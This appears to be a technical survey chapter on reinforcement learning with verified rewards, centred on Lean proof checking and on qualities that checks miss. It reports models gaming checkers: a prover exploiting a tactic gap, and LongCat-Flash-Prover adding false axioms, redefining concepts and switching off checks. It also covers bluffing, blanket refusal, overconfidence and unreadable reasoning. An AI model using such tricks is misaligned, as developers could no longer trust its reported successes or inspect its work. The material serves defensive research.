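| August 10 | Some propositions not recognized as such | An external checker such as nanoda, but not Comparator alone |
| August 10 | Clash with names the kernel uses internally | Comparator |
| August 10 | Fault in the system for combining files | Comparator |
| August 21 | Stored answers that depended on the order of earlier questions | Nanoda |
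| August 21 | Malformed terms not rejected when the kernel asks whether they are propositions | Probably lean4lean, but not nanoda |
| August 21 | Overflow in a memory counter | Kernels that don't run on Lean's own runtime software |

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported the three faults in the last rows using the company's internal models. According to Lean's notes of August 21, 2026, an OpenAI agent then produced two different exploits for one of them.

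Ordinary proofs are unlikely to trigger these faults by accident. To trigger the July 28 fault, a file must contain a program that sends a malformed definition straight to the kernel, bypassing the part of Lean that normally reads definitions and would have rejected it. According to Lean's notes of September 14, 2026, the three August 21 faults need a deliberately constructed input and matter mainly for proofs from untrusted sources. A policy in training is an untrusted source because it is rewarded for anything the checker accepts.

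### Programs around the kernel

A Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean processes it. New tactics are programs of this kind, so forbidding all such programs would remove a useful part of the language. But these programs run in the same memory as the kernel and can pass it corrupted data.

In January 2026, *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, 2026) "proved" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines by exploiting a flaw in the fast built-in code that Lean's kernel uses for whole-number arithmetic. When the file gave it a malformed number, that code returned true for two contradictory comparisons. Two programs for rechecking proofs, lean4checker and SafeVerify, also accepted the result because they load the binary files in which Lean stores checked work, and those files preserved the malformed number. Comparator rejected the proof because it writes the proof out as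 text and reads it back in, which turned the malformed number into an ordinary one.

In the discussion that followed, Henrik Böving, who develops Comparator, described everyday Lean as a fast path that assumes a well-meaning user. He expects it will always have weaknesses that a hostile user could exploit, and suspects the same is true of Rocq. Vlad Tsyrklevich asked why anyone but the AI companies should care. Mathematicians checking their own work may well not need to, but people who use proof assistants as reward in reinforcement learning do.

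False proofs can also get through by way of the compiler. Lean can settle a calculation by compiling it and running the result, which is much faster than having the kernel work through it. The proof then depends on the compiled code giving the same answers as Lean's logical definitions. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in September 2026, reported a text-handling function whose definition gave an empty string in an extreme case, while the compiled code gave a whole sentence. That contradiction could be used to prove any statement, and Lean's editor displayed the resulting proof with its usual check marks.

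Trail of Bits points out that the kernel was not at fault. A proof that relies on compiled code depends on an additional axiom, and Lean listed that axiom for this proof alongside the three standard ones. A reward program that checks the list can reject such proofs, but one that checks only for errors will accept them.

Reading the list of axioms a proof depends on would also have caught an exploit by a trained policy. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, with reinforcement learning on Lean's verdicts, and reported in 2025 that the model had learned to exploit a fault in Lean 4.9.0. Under certain conditions, a tactic that searches the library for useful facts left a gap in the proof without issuing the usual warning about a placeholder. The file compiled and didn't contain the word "sorry", but the proof still depended on the placeholder axiom.

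Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, ran the model on PutnamBench, a set of 659 formal problems from a university mathematics competition, and checked which axioms each compiled proof used. With 32 attempts per problem, this audit removed 4 apparent successes from plain sampling and 11 from a tree search guided by Lean's verdicts. With 128 attempts, it removed 8 and 19. Vamshi and Yang don't attribute the difference between the two methods to the search. The removed counts are large for this benchmark, where a stronger model, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, solved only 18 problems with 32 plain attempts each.

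### Files that change the problem

Even with a perfect kernel and no extra axioms, the rest of a Lean file can change what the theorem means. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a 560-billion-parameter model from Meituan learned to do this. In training, the model received a formal statement and had to return a complete Lean file with a proof.

The reward program checked that Lean accepted the file and that the target theorem matched the original. The model could change everything else in the file, because a legitimate proof often involves splitting a hard problem into smaller results, called lemmas, and proving those first. On PutnamBench, the finished model solved 28.9% of problems when it planned a proof around lemmas and 10.4% when it wrote the proof as a whole, with the same budget and access to Lean in both cases.

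Around step 80 of reinforcement learning, the share of accepted proofs shot up. The Meituan team investigated and found that the policy was cheating. They sorted its methods into nine types, most of which fall into a few families:

- adding an assumption that the problem does not grant, such as a false axiom or a contradictory condition that applies to the whole file;
- redefining a concept that the statement uses, so that the same words describe an easier problem;
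- ending the check before Lean reached the theorem, or switching off a safety check;
- changing how Lean reads the text.

If a file redefines "divides" so that every number divides every other, a hard problem about divisors becomes trivial while its wording stays the same. The proof assistant's kernel then correctly accepts a proof of the trivial version.

The team wrote a program that breaks the whole file into its grammatical parts and looks for such changes. They added it to the reward, returned to step 80 and continued training from there. Then they had both versions of the model write proofs for 1,024 training problems:

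| Checks that the proof passes | Cheating model, step 100 | Repaired run, step 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Lean accepts the file | 97.9% | 69.8% |
| The target theorem is also unchanged | 97.6% | 68.6% |
| The rest of the file is also free of forbidden changes | 27.9% | 48.7% |

Comparing the target theorem with the original removed only 4 of the cheating model's 1,003 accepted proofs, while inspecting the whole file removed another 713. The model had learned to leave the target theorem unchanged and alter the rest of the file. It also produced fewer genuine proofs than the repaired run, despite training for slightly longer.

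In the repaired run, about 30% of the proofs that Lean accepted still failed one of the stricter checks. The policy may have kept some of the habits it had learned by step 80, or the new program may reject a few legitimate proofs. The paper doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

The list of nine types came from reading what this policy produced, so it may not cover tricks the policy hadn't found. An example proof plan in the paper uses compiled code to compute the least common multiple of 8 and 3. This suggests that training accepted proofs that rely on the compiler, the weak point that Trail of Bits later exploited.

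### Statements that don't say what was meant

A translation into Lean can misstate the original problem, for instance by dropping a condition, setting a wrong range or describing a different object, and Lean does not detect the error. If the translation includes contradictory assumptions, any conclusion follows from them, so Lean correctly accepts a proof that is irrelevant to the original problem.

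Such errors occur even in public benchmarks. The Meituan team found official statements that did not match their problems and replaced them with translations by their own model. During training, most statements also came from a model. Lean could check that a statement was well formed, but two other language models, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B, judged whether it matched the original problem, and the team combined their votes.

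The judge in this part of the loop is no longer a verifier in the sense used here. LongCat-Flash-Prover translated 99.2% of the problems in MiniF2F correctly in at least one of eight tries, according to the two models' votes, and 100% when it could run a consistency check as it worked and revise a statement until the check accepted it. The score therefore measures agreement with the judges and would not reveal any error that they tend to overlook.

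A statement that differs from its source matters less when the policy only writes proofs, because it still gives useful practice, as AlphaProof's training showed. If the policy also writes the statements, it can earn reward by making them easier, provided the judges don't notice.

A finished proof that Lean accepts may not support the claim somebody wants to make with it. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) separates two tasks that people often confuse. In the first, people have already translated the theorem correctly, and an AI system has to find any proof that Lean accepts. In the second, the system has to translate a written argument faithfully, including its definitions and steps. Success at the first task shows that the theorem holds, but the written argument may still be wrong.

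Their main example is OpenAI's announced solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. They show that the Lean proof does not correspond to the proof in the accompanying paper. The result may still be true. According to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code reflects a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

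Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the standard example of a question that no program can always answer. Their result concerns all possible texts and does not establish how often a translation of one particular theorem goes wrong. An expert can usually check a short formal statement against the original. This is harder when the statement depends on many new definitions, because a mistake in any of them changes its meaning.

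Few people may be doing this reading. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who are learning Lean, recommends several tests to run before trusting AI-generated Lean code, and notes that nobody has systematically run them on these papers. Three papers, none with Lean code, were later removed from the collection because of a sign error. This is only weak evidence that the check helps, because three papers picked at random would all lack Lean code about one time in six.

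### Separate processes and second kernels

Each layer has its own defense. Comparator guards against programs that tamper with the kernel's memory by passing the proof on as text and restricting what the file's programs can read and write. Listing the axioms a proof uses exposes placeholders, invented assumptions and reliance on the compiler. Edited files can be caught by comparing the submission with a trusted copy of the problem, including every definition the statement uses. A person or a judge model has to compare the formal statement with the original problem.

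The usual defense against faults in the kernel is to check proofs with another kernel. A June 2026 presentation from Lean lists kernels written in C++, Rust and Lean, and a public site where anyone can submit a kernel. When two kernels disagree about a proof, at least one of them has a bug.

How much a second kernel helps depends on whether it fails on the same proofs. If $A$ means that the first kernel accepts a particular false proof and $B$ means that the second one does, then

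$$P(A\text{ and }B)=P(A)\,P(B\mid A).$$

Suppose a policy writes a false proof that passes the first kernel once in ten million attempts. A run of 80 million attempts would produce about eight such proofs. If the second kernel had unrelated faults and also failed once in ten million attempts, the chance that any false proof passed both would be less than one in a million. But if a third of the false proofs that passed the first kernel also passed the second, the run would produce between two and three that passed both on average, and the chance of at least one would be 93%.

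The figure of one in three is only an illustration, but it matches the three faults that Lean fixed on August 21. Nanoda caught the exploits for one, was immune to another, and accepted the false proof for the third. The Hindustan Times article *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* says that a bug in one kernel is unlikely to be present in another. That may be true of simple programming slips, but two programmers who implement the same rules can still overlook the same case. This seems to have happened here, even though they used different programming languages.

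Copied code is a more obvious source of shared faults. Lean4lean had the July 28 bug because it ported the official kernel's treatment of such definitions. It probably didn't have the August fault that nanoda shared, so the two alternative kernels covered different gaps. Carneiro is also using Lean to prove that lean4lean's kernel follows Lean's rules. That proof doesn't yet cover the part with the bug, and de Moura says completing it would have exposed the mistake.

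Using checkers with different faults isn't always enough either. The Collatz file got past both kernels by using a different fault in each. Lean's notes of July 28, 2026 therefore advise anyone who checks potentially malicious proofs to keep nanoda up to date as well. A loop can make such combinations harder to find by returning a single verdict that is positive only if every checker accepts, because a policy that earned partial credit for each checker could learn to get past them one at a time.

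### Rare faults and long searches

The case for trusting Lean in training is that its kernel is small, many people examine it, and developers fix known faults within hours or days. Both documented cases of policies cheating in training exploited layers outside the kernel. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B used a gap that a tactic failed to report, and LongCat-Flash-Prover edited the code around the theorem. People and AI systems found the 2026 kernel faults by searching for them, and exploiting those faults takes expertise that ordinary proof-writing doesn't teach.

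That last advantage may be shrinking, because the models that found these faults are general-purpose, and developers train such models on mathematics and code together. Kernel faults also turned out to be less rare than they had seemed, since people found eight in about a month once they searched with AI models. That rate may partly reflect a backlog. Lean's developers have since added checks that reject malformed definitions even where nobody has found an exploit, so the next search may find fewer faults.

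As with faulty tests, training can start to reinforce an exploit after a single success on a problem that the policy can't solve honestly. A proof of False would then work on every other problem too. The chance of finding one in a run of 80 million attempts is nearly 100% if one attempt in ten million succeeds, but about 8% if one in a billion does. Rejecting files that contain their own programs or axioms lowers that success rate with far less effort than perfecting the kernel, because most known exploits need a custom program or axiom.

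The Meituan team noticed the cheating because the pass rate jumped. If cheating spread slowly, or only on the hardest problems, it could look like learning. Because proofs are files that can be rechecked, a developer can run the corrected kernel on every rewarded proof after each fix to Lean, look for the earliest one that now fails, and resume training from a version of the model saved before that proof was rewarded.

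## Properties the check never measures

A verifier can give the right verdict on every output while the policy drifts in ways the verifier doesn't test. Checking against an answer key doesn't measure whether the reasoning was sound, whether a person could follow it, or how much confidence the output expressed.

An unmeasured quality can change because it goes along with passing or failing. Suppose 30% of a policy's solutions to some type of problem derive the answer step by step, and 70% try small cases and guess the pattern. The derivations are right 40% of the time, since they offer more places to slip, and the guesses 60%. Out of 100 solutions, 12 derivations and 42 guesses pass. If the policy retrains on what passed, the share of derivations falls from 30% to 22%, although every verdict was correct. In general, let $T$ be 1 for outputs that have the quality and 0 for the rest, and let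 $r$ be the verdict. One round of filter-and-retrain changes the share of outputs with the quality by

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[Tr]-\mathbb{E}[T]\,\mathbb{E}[r]}{\mathbb{E}[r]}.$$

Training makes a property the check never measures less common if it correlates with failing the check and more common if it correlates with passing, as with DeepSeek-R1-Zero's habit of checking its own work.

A quality that takes effort can decline in the same way. If clear explanations use extra tokens and the training program cuts off long attempts, clear attempts are more likely to end before they reach an answer.

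Because the policy uses the same parameters in every situation, training in one situation can also change its behavior in others. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained a 3-billion-parameter coding model to judge whether short Python functions had bugs. Before one run, in which they trained it only on buggy functions, the model called 80% of correct functions correct. After 30 steps, it called none of them correct.

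### Overconfidence

A model is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Grading against an answer key rewards a lucky guess as much as a well-founded answer, so it does nothing to keep the model calibrated.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. For two-thirds of the questions, they removed one or both paragraphs, so the model often had to answer without enough information. They compared a right-or-wrong reward with one that also scored the model's stated confidence. To measure calibration error, they sorted answers into ten bands by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy.

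| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error on those datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward that also scores confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, the right-or-wrong reward reduced calibration error, but only because accuracy rose. After training, accuracy was 63% and the error was 0.37, which is what a model would get by claiming to be 100% sure every time. By the same arithmetic, its average confidence before training was about 93%. On the other datasets, accuracy hardly changed, so the extra confidence increased the error.

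The repair uses a *proper scoring rule*, a formula that gives the best expected score to an honest probability. Let $c$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $q$ be the stated confidence. The reward is

$$c-(q-c)^2 .$$

If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward is highest when the reported confidence $q$ equals $p$, where the reward is $p^2$. With $p=0.6$, honestly reporting $q=0.6$ earns 0.36 on average, while reporting $q=1$ earns 0.2. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also earns more by being right more often.

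The first term matters because, with the confidence score alone, a model that honestly reported a 30% chance of being right would score −0.21 on average. It could raise this to 0 by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence.

Changing the reward improved calibration much more than changing the prompt. When Damani and colleagues asked the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards to analyze its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the scoring rule had an error of 0.09 even without that analysis. But on unfamiliar datasets, it could still give contradictory answers to one question with confidences that added up to more than 100%.

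A scoring rule can also fail because of the training algorithm. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained Qwen3-4B to predict the chance that disrupting a particular gene would strongly affect a cell. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the result of a real experiment. The calibration error was 0.29 with GRPO and 0.04 when they removed the step that divides by the group's standard deviation, with almost the same accuracy.

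Suppose the true chance of an effect is 0.8, and three attempts predict 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. One experimental result scores all three. Their scores are close together if the effect occurs (−0.36, −0.22 and −0.11) and far apart if it doesn't (−1.20, −1.61 and −2.30). Subtracting the group's average from each score and then averaging over both results gives the honest prediction, 0.8, a weight of +0.02 and the overconfident one, 0.9, a weight of −0.02. Also dividing by the group's standard deviation makes the overconfident prediction's rare large loss about the same size as its frequent small gain. Its weight is then +0.70, while the honest prediction's is only +0.08.

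### Guessing and refusing

Grading against an answer key usually gives 0 to both a wrong answer and "I don't know". A guess with a 1% chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than admitting ignorance, so training makes the model admit ignorance less often.

One proposed remedy gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and $-\lambda$ for a wrong answer. Answering then has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only if the chance of being right exceeds $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which is 50% for $\lambda=1$ and 82% for $\lambda=4.5$.

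Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, found that a policy can respond to this rule by refusing almost everything. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mix of easy and hard factual questions for which answering everything loses points on average. On 500 easy questions that the model got right 94% to 97% of the time when forced to answer, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps in all three runs.

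The hard questions caused this, since the median stayed at 1.000 when the researchers removed only those questions' reward signal. The policy learned a general tendency to refuse because its parameters serve both kinds of question. This looks like progress in the training record because the average reward rises from a negative number towards zero.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation also removes the effect of the penalty's size once answers are rare. If one attempt in a group of 16 gives a wrong answer and the other 15 refuse, the wrong answer gets a weight of −3.87, whatever the penalty. A penalty of 4.5 then has the same effect as a penalty of 1, and the policy learns to answer whenever its chance of being right is above 50%, instead of the 82% that a penalty of 4.5 should require.

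Che and colleagues' fix removes refusal from training. The model always answers and reports a confidence, and a scoring rule sets the reward for that confidence. After training, a separate program withholds low-confidence answers. With this method, the share of questions answered rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. They gave correctness twice the weight of the confidence score. With equal weights, the expected reward would be $p^2$, where $p$ is the probability that the model answers correctly. This is almost flat near zero, so the model would gain very little from improving on questions it nearly always gets wrong. They read the confidence from the model's internal state with a small classifier, so the experiment doesn't test confidence that the model puts into words.

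The collapse doesn't always happen. Che and colleagues cite two projects, TruthRL and TIAR, that used a penalty of 1 to reduce made-up answers without runaway refusal. They suggest that answering earned a positive reward on average on those projects' training questions. In Che and colleagues' single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the model stopped answering within ten steps, stayed that way for about 6,000 steps, and then recovered on most of the easy questions.

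### Claims that no test can confirm

A similar problem arises when a verifier can check one verdict but not its opposite. Running a program on the right input can prove that it has a bug, but passing tests can't prove that it has none. In Bottman and Oblomkov's task, a model that calls a function buggy earns $r$ only if it supplies an input that exposes the bug. A model that calls the function correct earns $b$ with no check, even when it is *bluffing*, or calling a buggy function correct.

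If the model's attempts to expose a bug succeed with probability $p$, an honest attempt earns $pr$ on average, so honesty should survive when

$$\frac{pr}{b}>1 .$$

The coding model found a working input in 73.5% of its attempts. If both verdicts earned a reward of 1, an honest attempt would earn 0.735 on average and a bluff would earn 1, so the model should learn to bluff. To prevent this, the reward for the honest verdict has to be at least 1.36 times the reward for the other verdict.

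Bottman and Oblomkov tested this rule in seven settings, using two coding models, logic puzzles, and school mathematics problems. No run with a ratio above 1 collapsed. Some runs with ratios slightly below 1 also avoided collapse, because training raised the model's success rate before the model stopped making honest attempts.

To show that the check was responsible, a control experiment rewarded honest verdicts at random, with the same average reward at the start. At a ratio of 0.95, all four runs with the real check recovered, giving honest verdicts on 68% to 85% of the puzzles where a bluff was possible, while all four with random rewards collapsed. Random rewards don't train the model to improve its attempts.

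Too large a reward for the honest verdict also does harm. At a ratio of 3, one coding model judged only 45% of correct functions correct, down from 80% before training, and the other only 52%, down from 74%. Bottman and Oblomkov therefore suggest starting with a large reward and cutting it once the success rate has risen. In the harder puzzles, a model trained this way stayed at least 67% honest at a ratio where the same model fell to between 4% and 15% when trained at that ratio from the start.

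The models that collapsed could still tell the two kinds of puzzle apart internally, and their verdicts had changed much more than the information behind them. Before training the model on the easier puzzles, the researchers fitted a simple classifier to its internal activations. In ten models that collapsed after this training, the classifier still ranked the two kinds of puzzle correctly in 92% to 99% of pairs.

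In the school mathematics setting, saying "I don't know" earned a reward without risk, so collapse there meant refusing to answer. The model kept answering when the penalty for a wrong answer was about 3, and almost stopped when it was about 9. All these models had fewer than 4 billion parameters and trained for at most 200 steps, so the exact threshold may not carry over to large commercial models.

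### Rigor and readability

A model can reach a right answer without a valid argument. In *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), expert graders marked reasoning models' full solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad within hours of the problems' release. No model scored above 30%, and most scored below 5%, although the leading models already matched top human contestants on competitions that ask only for a number. Their skill at reaching answers had not brought equal skill at proof. The study compared finished models, so it doesn't show that training on answers made their proofs worse.

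Models' proofs have improved since, but the newer scores are hard to compare. LLM Stats' *USAMO 2026* lists a self-reported score of 36 out of 42 for MiniMax M3. Two language models grade that benchmark, and the lower of their marks counts. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes a harder test graded by human experts. They accepted proofs with minor, easily fixed flaws, and the result was still a "C–".

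Gupta and Joshi point out that whether a right answer with a flawed argument counts as an accepted error depends on the goal. The verifier made no mistake if the developer wants only the number, but if the developer wants valid reasoning, the reward has to measure that too. Lean checks the reasoning in formal proofs. For ordinary text, developers usually substitute a model that scores each step, but it may respond to wording instead of logic. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a policy trained against a step-scoring model lost 43% of its reward gain once the researchers rephrased its answers.

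The check doesn't measure whether the reasoning is readable. Reasoning earns credit whenever it leads to an accepted answer, so a notation that only the model can follow can earn as much credit as plain English. If a mixture of languages, like DeepSeek-R1-Zero's English and Chinese, led to right answers slightly more often or with fewer tokens, training would favor it. If the reasoning becomes hard to read, developers may no longer be able to look through it for cheating.

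### Variety and the distance penalty

A policy that solves a problem in ten ways gets the same reward as one that always repeats a single solution, if every answer is right. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that all mixtures of correct outputs score exactly 1, so the reward does not favor any of them.

Training favors the correct methods a policy already uses most. Suppose 30% of a policy's attempts solve a problem by algebra, 10% by geometry, and 60% fail. Each correct attempt gets the same weight, but algebra comes up three times as often, so it gets three times the total reinforcement. If each method has its own parameter, algebra's lead over geometry grows. According to a theoretical analysis in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a policy trained without a distance penalty collapses onto the valid strategies that were most likely at the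 start. This fits the finding by Yue and colleagues that trained models solve fewer problems than the original models when both get hundreds of attempts per problem.

The standard defense is a penalty for moving away from the original model. With the penalty, training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{a(y)},$$

where $a(y)$ is the original model's probability of output $y$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy from the original model. The best possible policy multiplies $a(y)$ by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Every correct output gets the same multiplier, so correct outputs keep their original proportions.

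For example, suppose the check doesn't measure whether the working is clear. Suppose also that 30% of the original model's attempts are right with clear working, 10% are right with unreadable working, and 60% are wrong.

| Policy | Right, clear | Right, unreadable | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| Best policy with $\beta=0.5$ | 62% | 21% | 17% |
| Best policy with $\beta=0.1$ | 75% | 25% | under 0.01% |

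Three-quarters of the correct attempts stay clear at either penalty strength. Without the penalty, a policy that wrote only correct but unreadable solutions would do as well as this mixed policy, since its reward would also be 1. With $\beta=0.1$, it scores 0.77 and the mixed policy scores 0.91, because the mixed policy stays closer to the original model.

The penalty covers traits that nobody thought to measure, but it preserves the mix only among outputs that pass the check. So in the example of derivations and guesses, the best policy under a weak penalty would still produce 22% derivations instead of 30%. The penalty also preserves the original model's faults, such as claiming 93% confidence while being right 40% of the time.

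A neural network may also be unable to reach the ideal mix. Dymetman gives an example of this with a model that has three right answers and two wrong ones. One policy is right 93% of the time and keeps the right answers close to their original proportions. Another is right 98% of the time but gives the same answer in 88% of attempts. From the formula, the varied policy scores higher only if $\beta$ is above about 0.06. Che and colleagues put typical values between 0.001 and 0.05, so these values would favor the repetitive policy in this example.

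The penalty's pull can also disappear when the policy needs it most. Write $P$ for the policy's probability of answering a question instead of refusing, and $v$ for the logarithm of the odds, $\log\frac{P}{1-P}$. Che and colleagues show that the pull on $v$ back towards its original value $v_0$ is

$$\beta\,P(1-P)\,(v_0-v).$$

If the original model answered 99% of the time, the penalty's pull back toward it is 100 times weaker when the policy's answer rate $P$ has fallen to 0.1% than when it was 50%, even though the policy is further from the original. This happens because the penalty averages over the policy's current outputs, and a policy that almost never answers produces almost no answers to correct. In Che and colleagues' collapsed models, both the reward's push and the penalty's pull had fallen to practically zero. A penalty averaged over the original model's outputs would keep pulling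 the policy back.

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) measured the penalty's effect in a self-judged loop that rewarded models for their own certainty. Compared with no penalty, a small one ($\beta=0.005$) slowed the rise in certainty and the loss of randomness at both 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, but didn't stop them.

Developers can also target variety directly. Yang and colleagues, for example, gave less weight to problems on which nearly all attempts agreed. In training with an answer key, the same rule would mostly reduce the weight of problems the policy already solves reliably. It wouldn't preserve different ways of reaching the same answer, because it compares only final answers.

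### Training on other tasks

Another way to protect an unmeasured quality is to add training that exercises it. Damani and colleagues did this in their mathematics experiment by first training the model on 500 examples of how to reason about uncertainty, written by DeepSeek-R1. After reinforcement learning with the scoring rule, its calibration error on five datasets outside mathematics was 0.18, compared with 0.25 without the examples. But its accuracy there was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without the examples and 47.8% for the original model. The researchers suspect that training on the examples made the model lose other skills.

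Training only on right-or-wrong mathematics rewards had raised accuracy on the same five datasets from 47.8% to 52.5%. So training against a narrow check can preserve or even improve unrelated skills, while training meant to protect one quality can damage another. Developers can catch these side effects only by testing those skills separately.

Training for properties the check doesn't measure can conflict with the main reward. If this training comes first, later steps can undo it, and if it comes last, it can weaken what the model learned from the check. Qualities such as readability also have no answer key, so training for them usually requires a learned reward model to score the outputs.

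## Training on verified and learned rewards together

Most of what people ask a chatbot to do can't be checked automatically. Yang and colleagues give creative writing, open-ended questions and complex agent tasks as examples, because several different results may be good. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, similarly treats mathematics and competition programming as verifiable, but writing a research report as usually not. A developer who wants one model to do both kinds of task needs a verifier for some prompts and a learned judge for others.

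The simplest arrangement checks mathematics against an answer key, runs tests on programs, and scores advice with a reward model. A wrong mathematics answer gets no reward for sounding pleasant, because the reward model never scores it. But every prompt updates the same parameters, so a habit that the reward model encourages can still spread to the mathematics.

### Adding a learned score to a check

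Developers may also want both kinds of judge on one prompt, since a correct solution can be badly explained. Let $c$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $s$ be a learned score for how good the answer seems. A weighted sum gives the reward

$$r=c+ws .$$

Suppose a right but terse answer has a learned score of 0.4, and a wrong but polished one has 0.9. The right answer earns $1+0.4w$ and the wrong one $0.9w$, so the wrong one wins when $w$ is above 2. The alternative is a *gate*, which counts the learned score only if the answer passes the check:

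$$r=c\,(1+ws).$$

| Weight $w$ | Right but terse, either formula | Wrong but polished, weighted sum | Wrong but polished, gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 0 |

A weight below 2 isn't necessarily safe. If the reward model scored the correct answer 4 and the wrong answer 9, the wrong answer would get the higher total reward at any weight above 0.2.

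The policy chooses between ways of working, not between finished answers. On a hard problem, suppose careful work is right 20% of the time and has a learned score of 0.4, while a polished guess is right 5% of the time and has a score of 0.9. With the weighted sum, careful work earns $0.2+0.4w$ on average and guessing earns $0.05+0.9w$, so guessing earns more when $w$ is above 0.3. With the gate, the averages are $0.2+0.08w$ and $0.05+0.045w$, so careful work earns more at every weight. Even with the gate, though, if polished guesses were right 15% of the time, they would earn more than careful work once $w$ passed about 0.9.

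GRPO can cancel the effect of the weight $w$ on the learned score. Suppose all sixteen attempts at a problem are wrong, and the learned score is 0.9 for the eight polished attempts and 0.4 for the eight terse ones. Their rewards differ only in the $ws$ term, so after GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, the polished attempts get an advantage of +1 and the terse ones −1, whether $w$ is 3 or 0.01. On problems the policy can't solve yet, even a tiny learned term therefore trains it to be polished as strongly as a large one would. With the gate, all sixteen attempts get a reward of 0, so the problem has no effect on training.

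### Tulu 3 and DeepSeek-R1

The Tulu 3 team kept the two kinds of training in separate stages. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), they trained first on about a million example answers, then on about a million pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with RLVR. The middle stage used *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which learns from the pairs themselves. In DPO, no reward model scores the policy's new answers, so the policy has none to exploit.

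*Tulu 3* also tests the weighted sum. In runs on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the Tulu team added a reward model's score to the result of the check, at six strengths of the distance penalty. The check alone gave better results on the GSM8K test, and the added scores made results noisier, especially the average over all benchmarks. When the check alone set the reward, runs went best if PPO's second network, which predicts the average reward, started as a copy of a reward model.

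*DeepSeek-R1* describes a final stage of 1,700 steps that used both kinds of reward. Mathematics, programming and logic had rule-based checks throughout, and DeepSeek added general prompts and preference rewards only for the last 400 steps. It had 66,000 general questions about helpfulness and 12,000 about harmlessness, with a separate reward model for each set.

DeepSeek kept training with the learned reward short because it had seen reward hacking. When it trained with the helpfulness reward model, the scores from that model kept rising while the policy's results on Codeforces, a programming competition site, got worse. DeepSeek concluded that a learned reward becomes easier to exploit as training goes on, and that it should run reinforcement learning for only hundreds of steps on tasks without a reliable signal. By contrast, DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on external checks alone for 10,400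 steps.

A quality like readability can sometimes be rewarded without a learned judge. To stop the model from mixing languages in its reasoning, DeepSeek added a reward term that a program can compute, the share of words in the intended language. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, the mixing grew steadily worse without this term. With it, the mixing stayed under control, mathematics scores were about the same, and programming scores were slightly lower.

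### Rubrics

A *rubric* is a list of written criteria for judging an answer, often made for one particular prompt. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the basic reward as

$$r(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, s(c_k,x,y),$$

where $s(c_k,x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ on criterion $c_k$, and $w_k$ is the weight of that criterion. A program can score some criteria, such as a length limit, and a language model usually scores the rest. Developers can see which criterion earned the points, which a single number from a reward model doesn't tell them.

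Summing the scores still lets style make up for a wrong answer. Suppose a rubric gives 3 points for a correct result and 1 point for each of five style criteria. A wrong answer with perfect style gets 5 points, while a right answer that meets only one style criterion gets 4. Awarding style points only to correct answers would fix this, but this requires a way to check the result.

Checklists of yes-or-no criteria are easy to add up but coarse, while written critiques can express more but are hard to turn into a number. Shan and Shao treat scales with a description for each level as a middle ground.

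Some recent methods revise the rubric as the policy learns. *AMARIS* (2026) uses a language model to do this. The model's instructions include a sample rubric that gives +1 for acknowledging the user's premise, −2 for sycophancy, and +3 for recognizing and refusing a harmful request. They tell the model to lower the weight of skills the policy has mastered, merge criteria that reward the same thing twice, and avoid drastic changes while training is going well, because such changes can destabilize the policy.

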